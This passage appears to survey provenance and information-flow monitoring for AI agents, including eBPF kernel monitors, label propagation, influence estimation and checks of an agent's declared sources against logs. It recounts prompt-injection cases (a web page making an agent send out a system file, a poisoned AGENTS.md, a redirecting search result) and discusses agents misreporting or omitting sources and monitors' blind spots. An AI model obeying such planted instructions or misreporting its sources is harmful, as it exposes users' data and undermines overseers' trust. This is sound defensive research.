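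Agent-Warden assumes that the agent's software may be compromised, but it trusts the hardware, the kernel, the eBPF verifier and the privileged program that loads the monitor. Its record is independent of the agent only if the agent controls none of these trusted components.

### How well Agent-Warden worked in tests

To test the file rules, Cui and colleagues had an agent start a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script on the same machine then read the file and wrote to its own log. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain of events. Langfuse, a tool that records events reported by an agent's application, captured the agent's part but nothing the monitoring script did. Langfuse can connect programs that pass on a shared trace identifier, but the monitoring script had no code for this.

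Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the markers and two types of processor, and it succeeded in all 120 runs. This shows that the rules work as intended on a chain they had defined in advance. They did not measure how many unrelated files and processes would pick up a marker during a normal working day.

Their own test suggests that the number could be large. The monitoring script started a small utility, which read the file and exited, and the fourth rule then marked the script. A process keeps its markers while it runs, so every file the script writes from then on will also be marked, including files about unrelated matters.

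The monitoring added little running time. Cui and colleagues timed a loop that started processes, ran commands, and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. With monitoring, the loop took 0.2% or 1.1% longer on a desktop processor, depending on the storage method, and 3.5% longer on a slower ARM chip. The 0.2% had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it is indistinguishable from no slowdown. The loop didn't call a language model. A real agent spends much of its time waiting for one, so its relative slowdown would probably be smaller.

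### Connecting system events to what the model wrote

Agent-Warden can record that a script read the contract, but not which of the model's replies led the agent to run the script. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, set out to connect the two. Agents usually exchange encrypted messages with a model on a remote server. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt these messages, and reads the text on the unencrypted side. It separately records system calls by the agent and every process descended from it. To match a reply with the actions that followed, it uses three clues:

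- whether the acting process descends from the agent
- whether the action came shortly after the reply, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call

A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious activity. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This was a single case, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model raises false alarms.

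The AgentSight paper claims that the three clues together "definitively establish" what caused an action. This is too strong, because AgentSight observes the reply and the system call but infers the link between them. If two subagents run similar commands within the same half second, the clues may fit both.

ExecWeave handles such cases more cautiously. It looks for processes that match a command in the agent's log, normally within three seconds, and draws a link only if it finds exactly one. It still links the command to the wrong process if the recorder missed the right one and a single similar process remains. Wong and Chen demonstrated this error, and they mark all such links as inferred, not causal.

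*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the matching by putting a label into the kernel when the model exchange takes place. Like AgentSight, it reads the decrypted messages. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it gives the thread that sent the prompt a new number. Child processes inherit the number, files that they write store it, and a process that later opens one of those files receives it. Network connections can carry it too. The log therefore records an action with the number of a model exchange, even if the action takes place days later in a process the agent did not start.

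In one case study, an agent session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that coding agents read. A later session opened the file and followed the instruction. The file's label let AgentLoupe link the second session to the exchange that had produced the text. The gap between the sessions was too long for AgentSight's time window, and neither session's process descended from the other's.

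AgentLoupe passes a label on as soon as a process opens a file, while Agent-Warden waits until the process has read at least one byte. AgentLoupe can therefore link a process to a file it never read.

Bao and colleagues compared how much the two monitors slowed three kinds of task that Zheng and colleagues had also used, though with different code and machines.

| Task | AgentSight, in its own paper | AgentSight, in the AgentLoupe paper | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | AgentLoupe in full |
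|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The first column averages three runs, and the others average five. In the first two tasks, the model's response time varies from run to run, which could account for several percentage points. Compilation gives the clearest comparison because it involves few model exchanges. In that task, almost all of AgentLoupe's overhead came from passing labels between processes and files, which AgentSight does not do.

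### Earlier systems and dependency explosion

The idea that the operating system should keep this record is about twenty years old. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) argued that the storage system should collect a file's history automatically, instead of people keeping notes in a separate database. TaintDroid (Enck and colleagues, 2010) tracked private information through smartphone apps as they ran. Cui and colleagues cite TaintDroid as an inspiration for their four rules.

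*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, a successor to PASS. It reports that members of the group had worked on PASS and a similar system, LPM, but struggled to keep each system's code up to date with new releases of Linux and eventually gave up on both. CamFlow therefore uses hooks that Linux already provides for security checks. It stores its record in the W3C's provenance vocabulary. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) extended CamFlow to record individual threads within a process and to build the graph inside the kernel instead of reconstructing it from a log.

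All these systems face a problem known as dependency explosion. The kernel records what enters and leaves a process but not what happens inside it, so the record of a long-running process may link everything the process has read to everything it writes.

Say the runtime stays open all day while the agent reports on 100 suppliers. For each supplier, it reads one contract, writes one report, and clears the model's conversation before starting the next. Each report depends on one contract, so there are 100 true links. A record that ignored the order of events would connect every report to every contract, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 links.

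CamFlow keeps track of the order by creating a new version of a process each time information flows into it. A report then links only to contracts that the process had already read. The first report has one link, the second has two, and so on, for a total of

1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050.

That is about half as many, but 4,950 of them are still false. The laboratory plots in the first section had the same problem, because PASS linked each plot to all the XML files the script had read. In the supplier case, the runtime's transcript contains the missing information. It shows when the conversation was empty, which the kernel does not record.

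AgentLoupe reduces the problem by starting a new label with each independent prompt. If the user requests each supplier report separately, each contract and its report share their own label. When a new label replaces an old one, AgentLoupe records a reference from one to the other, so a real influence across prompts remains visible. It also prevents an older label from overwriting a newer one and records the transfers it blocked.

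Denning's join would instead combine the old and new labels. AgentLoupe's groups stay small, but an investigator who checks only one label may miss a source that arrived under another. The method also makes no difference if the user asks for all 100 reports in one prompt. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that dependency explosion can still occur and that they have not measured how often their labels are wrong or missing.

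### The semantic gap

Even a complete list of system calls would not show what they were for, a problem researchers call the semantic gap. The kernel can record that a process read 40 kilobytes from `/srv/docs/0417.pdf`, but not that the document is an outdated version of the supplier's contract. A script that opens the contract to check its date may produce the same system calls as one that copies its prices.

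Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, published in February 2026, is a specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. It compares four places to put the check, including a gateway, the agent's own code and the kernel. Errico rates the kernel as the hardest to bypass. However, a kernel monitor detects calls such as `open()`, `write()` and `connect()`, not actions such as "send email" or "query database", and it has no access to the user's request.

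Some decisions depend on what the user asked for. Deleting database records is normally alarming, but it is correct if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. AARM states that kernel monitoring can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on opening a certain folder, but cannot by itself meet the requirements for decisions that depend on context. Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a second line of defence behind a system that has the context.

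AgentSight and AgentLoupe are consistent with this because they get their context from decrypted messages, which they read in the encryption library and not from system calls. The messages show what the user asked and what the model replied. But if the model writes that it opened the contract only to check the date, that is still the model's own account, and capturing it through eBPF proves that the model wrote it but not that it is true.

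An agent's log can also include activity that the operating system did not record. As Wong and Chen point out, a command in the log does not prove that the program ran, and text that a tool reports as a file's contents does not prove that anything read the file from disk.

### Remote services, other machines and shared memory

A monitor in the local kernel can record only what happens on its own machine. If the supplier agent queries a database through a remote MCP server, the local record shows a connection to that server and perhaps how much data came back. The server's operator would have to report which tables the server read and whether it passed the query to another service. The same limit applies to a hosted language model.

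When one organisation runs several machines, it can join their records. CamFlow identifies each network packet by details that both sides can read, such as the two addresses and the packet's sequence number. The sender's record of a packet usually matches the receiver's, so the data's history can be followed from one machine to the next. Both machines need to run the recorder, and equipment between them that rewrites addresses makes the matching harder.

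Memory shared by two processes is hard to track even on one machine, because once the kernel sets up the sharing, the processes exchange data without system calls. Pasquier and colleagues therefore assumed that anything flowing into either process reaches the shared memory, and that anything flowing out may have come from it. This avoids missing a source but creates more false links. Agent-Warden does not yet track shared memory, and Cui and colleagues list it as future work.

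## How to tell which accessed data shaped an output

A complete access record can rule sources out, but it doesn't show which of the remaining sources shaped the output. An agent searching a company's archive may put fifty documents into its context and write an answer from two of them, but the record lists all fifty.

The 48 extra documents take up an investigator's time. In a system that passes labels on, the answer also loses permissions because it takes the labels of all fifty documents.

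### How over-tainting grows during a run

Over-tainting gets worse as a run goes on, a problem security researchers call label creep. *APPA* (2026), which describes an information-flow system for agents, points out that each value admitted to a run can keep the run's label or tighten it, but never relax it. With three confidentiality levels and two integrity levels, the label can tighten at most three times before it reaches its strictest setting. The supplier agent used up all three changes on P, C and W, so even its later, unrelated work gets the strictest label.

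Suppose one document in fifty is untrusted and the agent reads documents at random. The chance that the run is still trusted after *n* documents is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after 10 documents, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100.

Hiding data in variables, as Fides does, delays this, and so does dividing tools better among agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, varied the structure of agent systems and measured how labels spread. The size of the system and how tools were allocated made a substantial difference, but no design fully prevented the loss of usefulness. They conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels.

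It is hard to say how much of the tainting is unnecessary. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined language model calls from open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs left no visible trace in the output. Those prompts averaged fewer than two inputs, and a programmer had chosen each input for a purpose, so the share is probably much higher for search results.

### Passing on only the labels that mattered

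In *permissive propagation*, an output takes only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test influence by removing documents and checking how likely the model still finds its original answer. They measure this with perplexity, which is low when the model gives each word of the answer a high probability. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ,

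perplexity(*y*) = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A smaller set of documents passes the test if it raises the perplexity of *y* by no more than a chosen tolerance λ. The procedure is:

1. The model answers from all the documents. The starting label is the join of all their labels.
2. For each label one step less strict, the software keeps only the documents that this label permits and computes the perplexity of the original answer again.
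3. If the increase is at most λ, the search continues with labels that are less strict still. If not, it abandons that branch.
4. The application picks one of the least strict labels that passed. The model then answers again from the permitted documents alone, and the system returns the new answer with the new label.

Here is how the search might go for the supplier report, with invented perplexities and λ = 0.2:

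| Documents kept | Label | Perplexity of the original report | Increase | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, W | confidential, untrusted | 1.30 | – | – |
| P, W | internal, untrusted | 1.35 | 0.05 | yes |
| P, C | confidential, trusted | 1.90 | 0.60 | no |
| W | public, untrusted | 1.75 | 0.45 | no |
| P | internal, trusted | 1.95 | 0.65 | no |

The agent would be almost as likely to write the original report without the contract, so it rewrites the report from P and W. The new version is labeled internal and untrusted, and staff without access to the contract may now read it.

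The guarantee comes from the rewriting in step 4, not from the perplexity test. The model writes the new report without the contract in its context, so no contract text can reach the report from there, even if the test was wrong or a hostile document manipulated it. A wrong test result can make the new report worse than the old one, but it cannot put the contract's contents into it. A little information can still escape, because the choice of label depended on all three documents. Someone who sees that the report came back as "internal" can guess that the contract made little difference to it. (More generally, a refused request can also convey information.)

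Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also make the method useless by putting distracting text in an untrusted document, which could prevent any better label from passing. If a trusted source contains the same information as an untrusted one, the answer can be labeled trusted, which they count as a benefit.

### How well permissive propagation worked, and its cost

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama-2, a model family from 2023. Their hardest test had 64 questions about the birth dates and social security numbers of invented people. Each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 85.9% of the questions with both models. When the researchers asked the models which documents they had needed, the smaller model was right 1.6% of the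 time and the larger 12.7%.

On questions about pairs of reliable and fake news articles, a less strict label was possible in 647 cases. The method found it in 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. But in about a fifth of the cases where the method relaxed a label, it dropped an article that the answer required. In 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a better label, the method found that label in 17 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, while asking the model found it in 9 and 16. The rewritten answers in those conversations matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did.

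The results depend heavily on λ, and the best value was much higher for the news articles than for the invented people. In both tests, the researchers scored the known correct answer instead of the model's own answer, which makes the task easier than in real use.

If the labels can be ranked from least to most strict, such as public, internal and confidential, the search needs at most one test per level. The software can also put the strictest documents last in the prompt, so it can reuse most of the earlier computation when it removes them. If the labels cannot be ranked, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of documents in the worst case.

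### Precision and recall for the supplier report

Suppose more removal tests confirm that P and W shaped the supplier report and C did not. We can then score each list of sources against {P, W}. Precision is the share of listed sources that were influential. Recall is the share of influential sources that are listed.

| Account | Sources listed | Precision | Recall | Label computed from the list |
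|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access record | P, C, W | 2/3 | 1 | confidential, untrusted |
| Agent's declaration | P, A | 1/2 | 1/2 | internal, trusted |
| Removal tests | P, W | 1 | 1 | internal, untrusted |

The access record is wrong only about the contract, and that error makes the report's label stricter than necessary. The declaration's errors are more dangerous because they let an untrusted report pass as trusted. The declaration's confidentiality level is correct only because the audit file happens to be internal, like the price list.

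The last row is perfect by assumption. Real removal tests make errors too.

### What removal tests can miss

**Redundant sources.** If the contract and the price list state the same price, the model can still get it from one when the other is removed, so neither seems to matter. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a prompt contains interchangeable copies. They also measured how often a removal test scored a source the model used above one it did not use, where chance is 50%. Across four models, the rate was 92.9–96.6% with one copy and fell to 54.0–68.8% with two more copies in the prompt.

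Removing the copies together solves this, but someone has to know which documents to group. Because documents can overlap in content, the label search by Siddiqui and colleagues can return more than one result. In one of their examples, documents A, B and C together contain everything the answer needs, and so do A and D together.

The test shows that the contract was redundant, meaning the agent could have written the supplier report without it. That is enough for a company that wants to release a rewritten version, but it does not show that the agent took the price from P. Someone investigating a wrong price in the report would still have to consider C.

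Data can also shape an output by affecting an earlier step. Suppose contract C mentions that another firm has bought the supplier, which leads the agent to fetch web page W about the new owner. Removing C from the final prompt leaves W in place, so the report barely changes, even though the agent would never have found W without C. Detecting this effect requires replaying the run from the point where the agent opened C. Fides covers this case by default because it gives a page the label of the call that fetched it. A system that relaxes labels would therefore have to test that call as well as the final report.

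The same prompt can produce different answers from run to run. Suppose the agent recommends the supplier in 70% of runs, with or without the contract. One run with the contract and one without will then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even though the contract has no effect. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues generated 30 responses for each version of a prompt. Siddiqui and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring one fixed answer, but their rewritten answer can still vary. Replaying a whole run is the noisiest option because each step may diverge.

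Some tests replace a source instead of deleting it, and the result then depends on the replacement. On one model, Xu and colleagues found 84 inputs that the model did use in producing its output, but for which one replacement changed the output and another did not.

Access logs don't record the knowledge a model stores in its weights during training, such as a supplier's revenue. This knowledge also distorts the tests for other sources. Removing a page that states the revenue changes nothing if the model would have produced the figure anyway. Running the model with no documents can show that its stored knowledge is enough to produce a sentence, but not that the sentence came from that knowledge. Permissive propagation can't account for stored knowledge either, because it controls which documents the model sees but not what developers trained it on.

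### Measuring influence inside the model

Newer methods try to avoid repeatedly removing data by examining the model's internal computation. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much small changes to a piece of the prompt would alter the next word. In one example, an address in the prompt had no effect on the output. *GIF* gave it a score of exactly zero, while a simpler measure gave it 9%.

Xu and colleagues show that a measured sensitivity near zero can be misleading. When a model is almost certain of a word, small changes to the input hardly affect the word's probability, even if the input decided the word. In their mathematical example, the measured sensitivity is about 0.00000004, yet a large change to the same input reverses the answer. Models are often this certain when they output a short decision such as "approve" or "reject".

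Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier words into the one it is producing. Each of the model's many attention heads distributes weights over the earlier words. For each head, Sightline adds up the weight placed on a given source's words as the model produces the output. A model can attend to a source without using it, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention indicate use.

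They then chose the cut-off so that Sightline should miss at most 1% of the sources that were used. With examples from 1,000 groups of programs, they would pick one used source at random from each group, rank the 1,000 by score, and set the cut-off at the tenth lowest. At this setting, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the unused inputs, depending on the model, while the best of seven earlier methods removed 22.4–37.7%. Sightline took 0.12–0.20 seconds per call, and in a test with an agent it eliminated about half of the unnecessary labels. If a model's internals are private, an open model can process the same prompt and output instead, with similar accuracy.

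The 1% is measured against labels from three language models, and a model also generated most of the text in the prompts. Firmer evidence comes from 476 cases in which a planted value appeared word for word in the output. Sightline detected all of them, but copying is the easiest kind of influence to detect.

### Reconstructing flows from the log with NeuroTaint

Someone investigating a past run often has only its log. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which searches such logs for paths from untrusted sources to sinks. It looks for copied or paraphrased content and for cases where a source influenced a decision but none of its text carried over. In one of the paper's examples, a poisoned search result states that all results must go to a certain web address. The agent then sends its results there instead of running code as planned, and the message it sends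 doesn't contain the instruction.

For each sink, NeuroTaint goes through a series of checks and stops when one succeeds:

1. It searches for a unique code that it added to the source's text while the agent was running.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the sink have in common.
3. It compares their meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text).
4. It compares the sink with separate pieces of the source, so that one relevant sentence is not lost in a long page.
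5. It gives a language model two versions of the agent's history, one with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder, and asks whether the agent would still have made the same call.

It also stores labels with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can connect a document from Monday with a report on Thursday.

The fifth check predicts what a replay would show without running one, and the judging model supplies its own confidence score. The log that NeuroTaint analyses also includes the agent's written reasoning, so part of the evidence is declared by the agent, and an agent that gave a false reason for a call could mislead the judge. All the flows NeuroTaint reports are inferred links.

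Cai and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. The table also includes a trivial detector that flags every scenario. F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1.

| Detector | Flows found | False alarms | Flows missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
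|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 13 | 92.1% | 93.5% | 0.928 |
| Fides, as tested | 108 | 106 | 92 | 50.5% | 54.0% | 0.522 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 200 | 0 | 50.0% | 100% | 0.667 |

The comparison with Fides is not very informative, since the tested version of Fides did worse than flagging everything. A system that carries every label forward should have many false alarms but few misses, at least within one session. The tested version raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, probably because of how it was connected to them, and this accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. NeuroTaint's lead over a detector that flags everything is better evidence that NeuroTaint works.

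Of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, ten involved content that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or later retrieved from memory, and three were cases of steering. Most of its false alarms occurred when the output was on the same topic as the source or came from the model's general knowledge. The supplier's contract could easily cause a false alarm, because a report on the supplier will resemble the contract whether or not the agent used it.

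The reported figures may also overstate NeuroTaint's accuracy. Cai and colleagues required a similarity of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons of meaning but 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If that refers to the harmless scenarios in the benchmark, the higher threshold built in a hint about the right answer, and the count of 16 false alarms is too low. The labels also describe what each scenario was designed to produce, not what happened in a particular run. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, recall fell to 54.7%, probably in large part because the stronger model resisted some of the attacks, so there was no flow to detect. Wang and colleagues list NeuroTaint as a preprint without peer review, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues published their method in a refereed journal in 2025.

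The audit takes only about a quarter of a second per step, and it does not slow the agent down because it runs afterwards.

### Linking sentences to sources with LMLineage

NeuroTaint traces actions, while *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) assigns a source to each sentence an agent writes. It runs on a separate server from the agent. For each output sentence, it finds the best-matching passage in every input document, compares the sentence with these passages using embeddings, and picks the closest. It uses the similarity score as that source's share of the sentence and attributes the rest to the model's own knowledge. In one session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

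It is easy to read too much into these percentages, because LMLineage measures resemblance and doesn't test for influence. A heavily paraphrased sentence has a low similarity to its source, so part of it counts as the model's knowledge even if the model took everything from the document. A sentence the model wrote from memory can closely match a page and be attributed to it. If P and C contain the same price in similar words, LMLineage has no good way to choose between them.

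Hou and colleagues tested whether the method could identify if a sentence came from the user's prompt, a web page or the model. It was right for 66–79% of sentences from three models, and for 55–63% when they combined the cases into longer conversations. The labels came from 71 sentences that a fourth model had written in answer to the same ten questions, so it is unclear how well they fit the other three models' sentences. The method's confidence scores were also a poor guide to which source was correct.

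Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence did worse, at 41–57%. A web page may contain thousands of sentences and a user's prompt only two or three, so the closest match is often on the web page by chance. This could happen in any comparison between a short document and a very long one.

### Why an influence estimate gives a weaker guarantee

If the runtime gives an output the labels of everything the model read, the model can't make the result too permissive, provided the labels are right and the record covers every channel. Relying on an influence estimate also requires the estimate to be right for that particular output. Xu and colleagues prove that neither low attention to a source nor low sensitivity to it can establish that the source had no effect.

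A low error rate also adds up over a run. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to the model, each with one influential source, and the estimator has an independent 1% chance of missing each source. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Because labels pass from one step to the next, one early miss can leave everything derived from that source without its "confidential" label.

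The 1% is an average, and it applies only if new calls resemble those that Xu and colleagues used to set the cut-off. An attacker has good reason to write a page that does not resemble them. No attack got past Sightline in the team's agent test, but one designed against it might. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the combined labels of all inputs as the only safe assumption for now, although it suggests research on labels that show how much information an output contains about each source.

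## How the observed record fills gaps in and overrides the declared one

Estimates of which sources influenced an agent's output can miss one, so a company that has to decide who may see the output is safer starting from the sources the agent accessed. It usually has two lists, the set O of sources that software outside the model recorded the agent reading and the set D of sources the agent says it used. For the supplier report, O = {P, C, W} and D = {P, A}. The price list P is in both sets, the contract C and the web page W are only in O, and the audit file A is only in D.

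### Matching the two lists

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a program, called a reconciler, that makes this comparison automatically. Their agent investigates computer outages and writes a structured account of every step. Three separate recorders log its messages to MCP servers, its shell commands, and any files added, changed or removed in its folders. After the run, the reconciler looks for steps that appear only in the agent's account or only in the logs.

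The reconciler also compares inputs. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. The tool name is the same in both accounts, so the error shows only in the input. Similarly, a supplier agent could truthfully report searching the company database but have looked up the wrong supplier.

The reconciler gives each run a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam report no results for it yet. A single score would be a poor basis for deciding who may read a report, because an agent that described 99 of 100 calls correctly but left out the contract would still score well. The company has to check the sources one by one to make that decision.

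### What each kind of match or mismatch shows

P is in both sets, so the company can conclude that the agent read the price list and disclosed it. How much the agreement adds depends on whether the two accounts could be wrong for the same reason. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) states more generally that a second source strengthens the evidence if it does not fail in the same way as the first. If the agent copied its list from the transcript, an error in the transcript would appear in both accounts. Wong and Chen guard against a related mistake in their recorder, ExecWeave, by counting events separately from the records that mention them, so that seventeen copies of one record are not taken for seventeen events.

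C and W are only in O, so the agent read them and did not disclose it. The company can conclude that their text was in the model's context and must take their labels into account. The mismatch alone does not show that the agent was hiding them, since ordinary reports leave out most of what an agent did. Vispute and Kadam therefore go too far when they say that unmatched entries indicate "hidden or fabricated actions".

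A is only in D, which is the hardest case to interpret. The agent may have made a false claim, or A may have reached it by a route that nobody recorded:

- The agent's long-term memory contained notes on A from an earlier session.
- The user pasted text from A into the request.
- A remote service, a subagent or a script read A and returned a result.
- The agent read a copy of A under another name.

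As Wong and Chen point out, a missing event does not prove that nothing happened. Before the company rejects the claim that the agent opened A in this run, it has to check whether its recorders covered every way to open A. The claim is false if only the runtime's own file reader can open the audit folder and the runtime logged every call to that reader. If the agent also ran a script with access to the folder, the claim may still be true.

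The reconciler could easily mistake an agent's honest statement that it consulted A for a fabrication. Its file recorder logs when files are created, modified or deleted, but not when a program reads them. If a Python script opened A, the shell log might contain only the command that started the script.

### A rule for combining the labels

The systems described so far suggest a rule for labelling the output, although none of them uses it in exactly this form. Write L(O) for the join of the labels of all sources in O, and L(D) for the same join over D. Let G be the set of known coverage gaps, meaning parts of the run that the recorders did not cover. For each gap, take the strictest label that data arriving through it could have, and write T(G) for the join of these labels. Then

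L(output) = L(O) ⊕ L(D) ⊕ T(G).

If there are no known gaps, T(G) drops out. The rule offers no protection against gaps that the company does not know about.

Because a join never relaxes a label, the agent's declaration can only tighten the restrictions on an output. Tightening is useful when the runtime has missed a source, such as contract text that an employee pasted into the request. If the agent lists the contract as a source, the report correctly becomes confidential.

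When the observed record has a gap, the agent's own report also cannot narrow the set of files assumed to have been read. Say the supplier agent runs a script that could have opened any file in the agent's account, and then reports that the script read only A. Under the rule, the gap still gets the strictest label among all the files the script could have opened. The company can get a less strict label by limiting the script's access beforehand. If the script can reach only a folder containing P and A, the gap is labeled internal and trusted.

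The rule treats the two directions differently because a needless restriction delays a report, while a wrong permission may expose a contract, and the company cannot undo the exposure.

Letting declarations tighten labels creates two problems. A hostile web page could get the agent to list the company's most secret file as a source, which would block the report. To prevent this, a program outside the model could remove a declared source if the recorders covered every route to it and found no access. Under this rule, rewarding an agent when its reports get through would also encourage it to leave sources out, so developers would have to reward honest source lists separately.

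### The outcome for the supplier report

Suppose the company lets all staff read documents labelled internal or lower. It also bars untrusted documents from triggering payments or serving as instructions for other agents. The table assumes that the recorders had no gaps.

| Basis for the label | Sources | Label | May all staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's declaration alone | P, A | internal, trusted | yes |
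| Observed record alone | P, C, W | confidential, untrusted | no |
| Both combined | P, C, W, A | confidential, untrusted | no |
| New run without C | P, W | internal, untrusted | yes |

If the company relied only on the declaration, it would send the report to everyone and might let it trigger a payment. The observed record includes the contract, which blocks circulation. Adding A changes nothing because A is internal and trusted.

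The company could now have someone with authority over the contract compare the report with C, remove any confidential terms, and approve the edited version for all staff. This would declassify the report from confidential to internal. It would still be untrusted because of W until someone checked the claims from the web page against a reliable source.

A reviewer can find copied sentences and prices fairly easily, but some disclosures are harder to spot. If the report advises renegotiating a contract before March, a reader may guess when the contract expires, even though the report quotes nothing from it.

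Alternatively, the agent could start again without access to C, the old report, or any notes based on the contract. Nobody would then have to judge how much of the contract remained in the text. The original report would keep its label.

The new run has to start from a point before the agent first opened the contract, C, because C may have led it to W. If the agent does not find W again, the new report will be less complete, but it will not depend on C.

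### Who may relax a label

The decision to relax an output's label has to come from outside the model that wrote the output, because that model has read the material that made the output untrusted. A hostile page could include instructions to declare the output safe. An agent can still ask for the label to be relaxed and give its reasons, but the request is also a declaration, so it can't relax the label by itself.

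*AGATE* (2026), a design for defending agents while they run, applies this principle to text that agents write themselves. It separates such text from material from the operator's approved sources and from anything else that entered the session. An agent does not gain authority to export text by writing it, and the operator decides separately which destinations to trust. If the supplier agent paraphrased the contract in its notes, it therefore could not send them out just on the grounds that the wording was its own.

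A useful declassification record would include who approved it, the old and new labels, the reason, and the exact version of the document. Without the version, someone could add contract terms after the review and circulate the result under the old approval.

### Sources that nobody can identify

Sometimes an agent names a source that matches nothing in the run. In Agent-Sentry, the model reports where each argument came from. If a reported source has no match, Agent-Sentry marks it as unknown, and later checks treat it as adversarial, meaning that an attacker could have supplied the value. This is the strictest possible choice for integrity. Agent-Sentry does not label data by secrecy, so a company that also wants to protect confidential data would have to treat unidentified sources as confidential.

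Agent-Sentry's language model, which judges the calls that its other checks leave unclear, can allow a call even when a source is treated as adversarial.

The reliability of that model therefore matters. Sequeira and colleagues tested it alone on their larger benchmark, using two prompts. With a prompt they had tuned, it allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With an untuned prompt, the figures were 82.0% and 75.5%. They acknowledge that it will not reliably detect a fake invoice that looks genuine except for the account number. In the version of Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, only 3.1% of decisions reach the language model.

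### How K-Dense BYOK keeps two records

The research assistant *K-Dense BYOK* (version 0.9.14, September 2026) keeps the declared and observed records separate. Its agent writes a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application logs every tool call and, as far as it can determine, the files each call read or wrote. The agent has no tool that writes to this log.

The developer, K-Dense, built the log in response to its own benchmark. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to the company's hosted product. Three language models judged each of the 1,602 runs and opened the files it left. They marked overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments, more often than any other fault. This figure covers overclaiming in general, not only false claims about sources. It may also depend on the choice of judges, which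 largely agreed on the ranking of the models but not on the absolute quality of the work.

The log gives each link between a step and a file one of three labels:

- *Observed* applies when a tool names the file it works on. It also applies when a command is opaque but a comparison of the working folder before and after it reveals a changed file.
- *Inferred* replaces "observed" when a neighbouring step could have made the same change.
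- *Declared* means that only the model asserts the link. The application never upgrades such a link.

The first label is too strong under the definitions in the first section. A link found by comparing two states of a folder is inferred, because no software recorded the write as it happened. The comparison also misses files that a command only read. The paper notes that most real scientific outputs come from running scripts, so a large part of an ordinary session would count as a gap under the rule above.

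The log is better at detecting changed versions. For each file, it stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. If even one character of the file changes, so does the code. Suppose the agent writes in its notebook that P gives a unit price of €12, and someone later updates P. The file's name still matches, but the note describes the old version. The application compares the fingerprints and flags the citation as stale. A comparison of O and D should therefore use fingerprints as well as names, since the name P could otherwise match in both sets while the contents differ.

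The recorder also has fixed limits, and it marks any step that exceeds one:

| Limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 files in a folder comparison | The step is marked as too large to compare fully |
| 512 MB for a file to be fingerprinted | The log keeps the size and time stamp and marks the missing fingerprint |
| 200 file links per step | The log drops the rest and reports how many |
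| 4 KB of tool arguments per step | The log keeps a shortened preview |

Such marks are valuable because they reveal gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed, so a company can include them in G. Other gaps leave no mark, so anyone who relies on the log has to know about them beforehand. The log does not cover jobs on rented cloud machines, and it misses a rewritten file if the size and modification time stay the same. It can also miss files written by a command that finishes before the application has first surveyed the folder.

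No evidence yet shows how accurate the log is. K-Dense employees wrote the paper and acknowledge the conflict of interest. Their evaluation compared the deliverables of three research platforms on 20 prompts and did not test the log. K-Dense BYOK scored well partly because its deliverables included records of the software environment, but the agent wrote those records itself, so they belong to the declared record.

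### When the observed record should not prevail

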